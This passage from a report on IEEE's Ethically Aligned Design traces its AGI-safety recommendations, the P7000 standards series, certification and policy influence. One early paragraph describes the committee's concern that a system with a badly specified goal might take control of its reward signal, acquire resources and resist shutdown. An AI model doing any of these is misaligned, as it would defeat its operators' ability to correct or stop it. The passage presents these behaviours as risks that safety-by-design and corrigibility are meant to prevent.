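At least some of them had already taken a public position. Clearpath had declared its opposition to "killer robots" in 2014, and the chapter lists Clearpath's statement as further reading.

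### What the AGI committee had recommended

In Version 1, the AGI committee argued that future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. It thought that unintended behaviour would become more dangerous as systems became more capable. For instance, a system with a badly specified goal might try to take control of its own reward signal, or it might acquire resources and resist being switched off because both would help it reach that goal.

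The committee's main advice was to consider safety from the start, since it may be hard to add later. Its example was the programming language C, whose designers chose a way of storing text that saved memory but left programs open to a common kind of attack, a weakness that was still causing damage decades later. The committee argued that some methods of building AI will likewise produce systems that are much harder to align with their operators' interests, and that a team may find it difficult to change methods late in development.

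It therefore recommended that systems be "safe by design", meaning that they should not need restraints if everything goes to plan. Researchers could still isolate or monitor a system, but only as a backup. Systems should also be "corrigible", which means letting their operators shut them down or modify them, and helping if the task is difficult.

The committee also advised organisations that aim to build very capable systems to set up review boards of impartial experts and decide in advance which events would trigger a special review. Possible triggers were a system that performed far better than expected, improved itself rapidly or failed to be corrigible. The committee said researchers should share safety work openly and be able to raise concerns outside their laboratory without retribution. It thought the case for openness was weaker for other results, because publishing them could carry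 risks.

Mallah and Malo Bourgon co-chaired the committee in 2016. Its other members were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley; Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Bart Selman of Cornell; and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. The chapter draws on papers by Christiano and Yampolskiy.

The language in Version 2 was more sceptical, referring to "alleged" AGI. The word may reflect general caution rather than a dispute with this committee, since the First Edition also refers to the "alleged potential for autonomous capacity" of intelligent systems in general.

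### What happened to the three chapters

The extended reality chapter came out in May 2020, fourteen months after the First Edition. Its committee had been working since 2016 on questions such as whether systems that must constantly observe their users are an acceptable trade-off. The later publication fits IEEE's explanation that the chapter needed more time.

It is unclear what happened to the chapters on weapons and AGI safety. IEEE had allowed for publication elsewhere, so the material could have appeared under another title.

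## How was the document received and used?

The easiest use of *Ethically Aligned Design* to trace is in technical standards. In the First Edition, IEEE listed fourteen standards projects, P7000 to P7013, and credited the Initiative's thematic committees with inspiring eight of them. The "P" marks a project still in development, and IEEE drops it on publication. IEEE called the series its first to focus explicitly on the social and ethical issues of a field of technology.

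### The fourteen projects

| Project | Subject | Committee IEEE credited | Supporting IEEE society |
|---|---|---|---|
| P7000 | Ethical concerns during system design | Methodologies | Computer |
| P7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | General Principles | Vehicular Technology |
| P7002 | Data privacy process | Personal Data | Computer |
| P7003 | Algorithmic bias | – | Computer |
| P7004 | Child and student data | Personal Data | Computer |
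| P7005 | Employer data | Personal Data | Computer |
| P7006 | Personal data AI agents | Personal Data | Computer |
| P7007 | Ontologies for ethically driven robots | – | Robotics and Automation |
| P7008 | Ethically driven "nudging" by machines | Affective Computing | Robotics and Automation |
| P7009 | Fail-safe design | – | Reliability |
| P7010 | Well-being metrics | Well-being | Systems, Man and Cybernetics |
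| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | – | Social Implications of Technology |
| P7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | – | Social Implications of Technology |
| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | – | Social Implications of Technology |

Only five of the thirteen committees were credited with inspiring any of the eight projects, and Personal Data inspired four of them. Havens co-chaired Personal Data and Well-being, and Chatila co-chaired Methodologies, so these two officers' committees inspired six of the eight. The Law committee wrote by far the longest chapter of the First Edition but was not credited with any project.

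The overlap between the document and the standards is probably greater than the credits show. P7012 has no committee listed beside it, yet the First Edition says that people need ways to create and manage the terms on which others get access to their data, which is close to a description of the project. P7009 covers fail-safe design, which also concerned the AGI committee, but a reliability engineer could have proposed it without having read about superintelligence.

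### From committee to standard

The Methodologies committee inspired P7000, a project to give engineers a model process for dealing with ethical concerns while they design a system. Ali Hessami, a specialist in safety systems, joined in 2017. He became the standard's technical editor and chair, and held both roles until IEEE published it in 2021, according to *Ali Hessami*, a biography from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection.

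In its First Edition chapter, published two years before the standard, the committee similarly told developers to use values-based design methods and to judge a system by its wider social costs and benefits as well as its economic value. Hessami had never chaired a thematic committee, so the later work was not just a continuation by the same few people.

P7001 shows more continuity. Alan Winfield co-chaired the General Principles committee when it recommended measurable, testable levels of transparency, and he then chaired the P7001 working group, as the World Economic Forum's *Alan Winfield* records. IEEE had already approved the project by the time Version 1 appeared, so the recommendation and the standard developed in parallel, rather than the standard starting from the published document.

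### The series in 2026

IEEE has published standards from at least four of the original fourteen projects. One is the 2021 design standard. In January 2026, AI Standards Hub, an online database, listed IEEE standards on algorithmic bias and privacy engineering, the subjects of P7003 and P7002, as published. The project on privacy terms, chaired by Doc Searls, produced IEEE 7012-2025 at least six years after it began.

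Three of the four standards describe a process to follow. The bias standard, for instance, gives users methods to certify how they tried to remove negative bias from a system. A company could presumably follow it carefully and still make a biased product, though outsiders would find it easier to see what the company had tried.

P7011, on rating news sources, was still in development under an acting chair according to IEEE's 2026 list of projects and standards, *PARs Under Development*. P7013, on facial analysis, had the same supporting society in 2019 but is not on that list as either a project or a published standard. IEEE may have dropped it or moved it to another group.

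The series has grown beyond the original fourteen. IEEE lists thirteen newer projects, numbered from P7010.1 to P7030, on subjects such as climate projections, forensic technologies, human-robot interaction, and generative and agentic AI in business. A second project on media, P7020, deals with accuracy and the integrity of sources.

Some of the new work covers themes from *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE 7014-2024 addresses systems that imitate an understanding of people's feelings ("emulated empathy"), and a 2026 companion document extends this coverage to general-purpose AI acting as a partner. The Affective Computing committee had worked on similar questions since 2016. P7016, on metaverse systems, has the phrase "Ethically Aligned Design" in its title.

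However, among the chairs of the thirteen newer projects, only Monique Morrow had chaired a thematic committee. She leads P7016 and P7030, which covers extended reality, the subject of her former committee.

### Certification

The First Edition made a case for certifying A/IS. Under technical dependability, one of the three "pillars" of its conceptual framework, IEEE wrote that better ways to verify systems could make them easier to audit and certify. In a note, IEEE added that competent agencies should do the certifying "with participation or control of public authorities", as they do for other technical systems.

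IEEE's own scheme began as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, or ECPAIS. Hessami became its vice chair and process architect in November 2018. In 2019 IEEE planned to write specifications on transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, and to define marks that organisations could seek for their products and services. According to CPDP, the programme later produced six suites of ethics criteria and a system for assessing products against them, which IEEE offers under the brand CertifAIEd.

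CertifAIEd was still active in July 2025, when IEEE described assessors who help clients evaluate their AI systems. IEEE also mentioned certifications for manufacturers and training for governments and non-governmental organisations, but gave no numbers for any of these.

ECPAIS gives companies a way to have their claims checked, which the First Edition does not do by itself. But certification is voluntary. IEEE described ECPAIS as a public-private collaboration through which organisations "can seek" certification, which is much weaker than the public control IEEE had recommended in the note.

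### Teaching and business

IEEE also created ten courses for working engineers and their managers that closely followed the document. Several of the instructors had helped write it. The Ethically Aligned Design University Consortium, which Hagit Messer chaired, had the larger aim of reaching every engineer at the start of their studies and getting the document into teaching at all levels worldwide.

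The consortium was still being set up when the First Edition came out. IEEE (2019) listed it among its main AI activities in slides for a meeting in Montreux that month. *Current Industry Connections (IC) Activities*, a later IEEE list of programmes under the framework that housed the Global Initiative, does not include the consortium, although it may have been based elsewhere in IEEE. Reaching every engineer was always far beyond what one volunteer consortium could do.

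In the First Edition, IEEE gave one example of the document's influence on business, IBM's guide for designers and developers, *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. The guide may well have drawn on *Ethically Aligned Design*, but IBM and IEEE were already connected through Francesca Rossi, who co-chaired the Embedding Values committee in every version and was on leave at IBM when Version 1 came out.

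IEEE expected to adapt the text to particular sectors "in the near future". Several years later, the renewed Global Initiative still had "toolkits" for industry and government among its goals.

### The Global Initiative after 2019

The Initiative is now the Global Initiative 2.0, and IEEE approved its renewal in March 2026. It keeps the reference number that the original programme received in 2016, so formally it is the same activity.

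The IEEE Standards Association says it now plans a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", arguing that developers should build safety into AI from the outset instead of mainly reducing risks afterwards. The AGI committee gave much the same advice in 2016. The association also plans to explore a new family of standards for generative AI and large language models, and to create a community of "AI Safety Champions" from people who took part in the earlier work.

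It is less clear who leads the Initiative. The Association's description of it does not name a chair. The Proceedings of the IEEE's undated biography, *Raja Chatila*, lists Chatila as chair, while Better Societies' *Raja Chatila*, also undated, describes him as a former chair. The Proceedings biography deserves more weight because it comes from an IEEE journal, but he could have stepped down since it was written. John C. Havens had moved to another programme by March 2024, when IEEE (2024) listed him as global director of Planet Positive 2030.

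Several of the original subjects now have programmes of their own:

- A well-being initiative dates from 2020. IEEE renewed it in June 2026 as the Global AIS Flourishing Initiative, a name that brings it back to Aristotle's *eudaimonia*.
- A group on extended reality, also from 2020, has continued from that committee's chapter and published IEEE white papers on privacy, education, medicine and other subjects.
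- A research group on autonomy and AI in defence systems dates from 2021. IEEE describes its task as collecting best practice on the development, use and governance of autonomous weapons.
- A project to write a guide to "ethically aligned standards" dates from 2022, and IEEE renewed this too in June 2026.

The work has therefore spread across IEEE, and the Global Initiative is no longer the only place for it.

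### Governments and international bodies

In the First Edition, IEEE wrote that the drafts had "informed collaborations" on AI governance with the United Nations, the European Commission, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that advises on economic policy) and many national and municipal governments. The Institute (2019), IEEE's own member magazine, added the European Parliament, UNESCO and UNICEF to the list.

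The claim that Ethically Aligned Design "informed collaborations" would be true even if IEEE's representatives had only discussed the draft at a meeting. The evidence for anything stronger varies a lot between these bodies.

The evidence of use is strongest for the European Commission. Its High-Level Expert Group on AI was drawing up ethics guidelines in 2018, and according to IEEE, the group's draft explicitly named *Ethically Aligned Design* as a major source of inspiration. If so, that is an acknowledgement from outside IEEE. The group must have used Version 1 or 2, because the First Edition refers to the draft guidelines and so came later.

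But Chatila was a member of the group while he chaired the Initiative, as the World Science Forum's *Raja Chatila* shows. He was well placed to bring the document to his colleagues' attention, but they might have reached similar principles without it. To establish influence, one would need a particular idea that the group took from *Ethically Aligned Design* and would otherwise have lacked. Ideas also travelled the other way. IEEE's section on technical dependability refers readers to the Commission's draft for more on trust.

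IEEE stated in a note that the document had been "guiding policy creation" for the OECD and the United Nations, but it did not name a policy or quote a text from either body. According to the OECD's *Raja Chatila*, Chatila spoke at an OECD event in 2021 and co-chaired a working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. Both came after the First Edition, and they show that he was in demand as an expert, but they do not show that governments adopted his committee's recommendations.

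IEEE had other such contacts through the Council on Extended Intelligence, which its Standards Association launched with the MIT Media Lab. The council promotes giving people control over their data and measuring prosperity by more than profit. Its members included people from the European Parliament and Commission, the OECD, the United Nations and Britain's House of Lords. They would at least have known about the document.

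More recently, IEEE has cited its standards when describing its role in AI policy. In its July 2025 statement, IEEE said it had contributed to an international exchange for AI standards, which a UN report on AI governance had called for. It also cited recognition in a report on AI standardisation by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Standards are a more plausible route to lasting influence because regulators can refer to them directly, but the document's own influence through them would be indirect.

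### Readers and users

Much of the early praise came from people close to the project. On Robohub, a robotics news site, Winfield called Version 1 "a remarkable achievement" and compared it to the requests for comments that defined the internet. He valued the mix of engineers, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, and saw the draft as a successor to a set of British principles of robotics.

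The Institute, an IEEE publication, reported that "thousands of experts" had given feedback over the three years. The published responses to Version 2 have only 73 entries, so "thousands" is possible only if feedback is counted generously, perhaps by including everyone who attended a meeting or joined a mailing list.

None of these numbers measures how many engineers have used the document at work. IEEE explained that they should pick out the General Principles that matter for a product, look up in a table which chapters deal with them, and check the product against the issues and recommendations in those chapters. IEEE called this "a simple form of impact assessment". It lets engineers skip much of the text, which brings it closer to the single page of questions that Karen Rivoire had wanted. But they still have to read whole chapters, and they get no test for whether the product passes.

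One of the four workstreams planned for the Global Initiative 2.0 is an awareness campaign to "revitalise" the 7000 series of standards and show what people can use it for. This hints that even the standards are less well known than IEEE would like.
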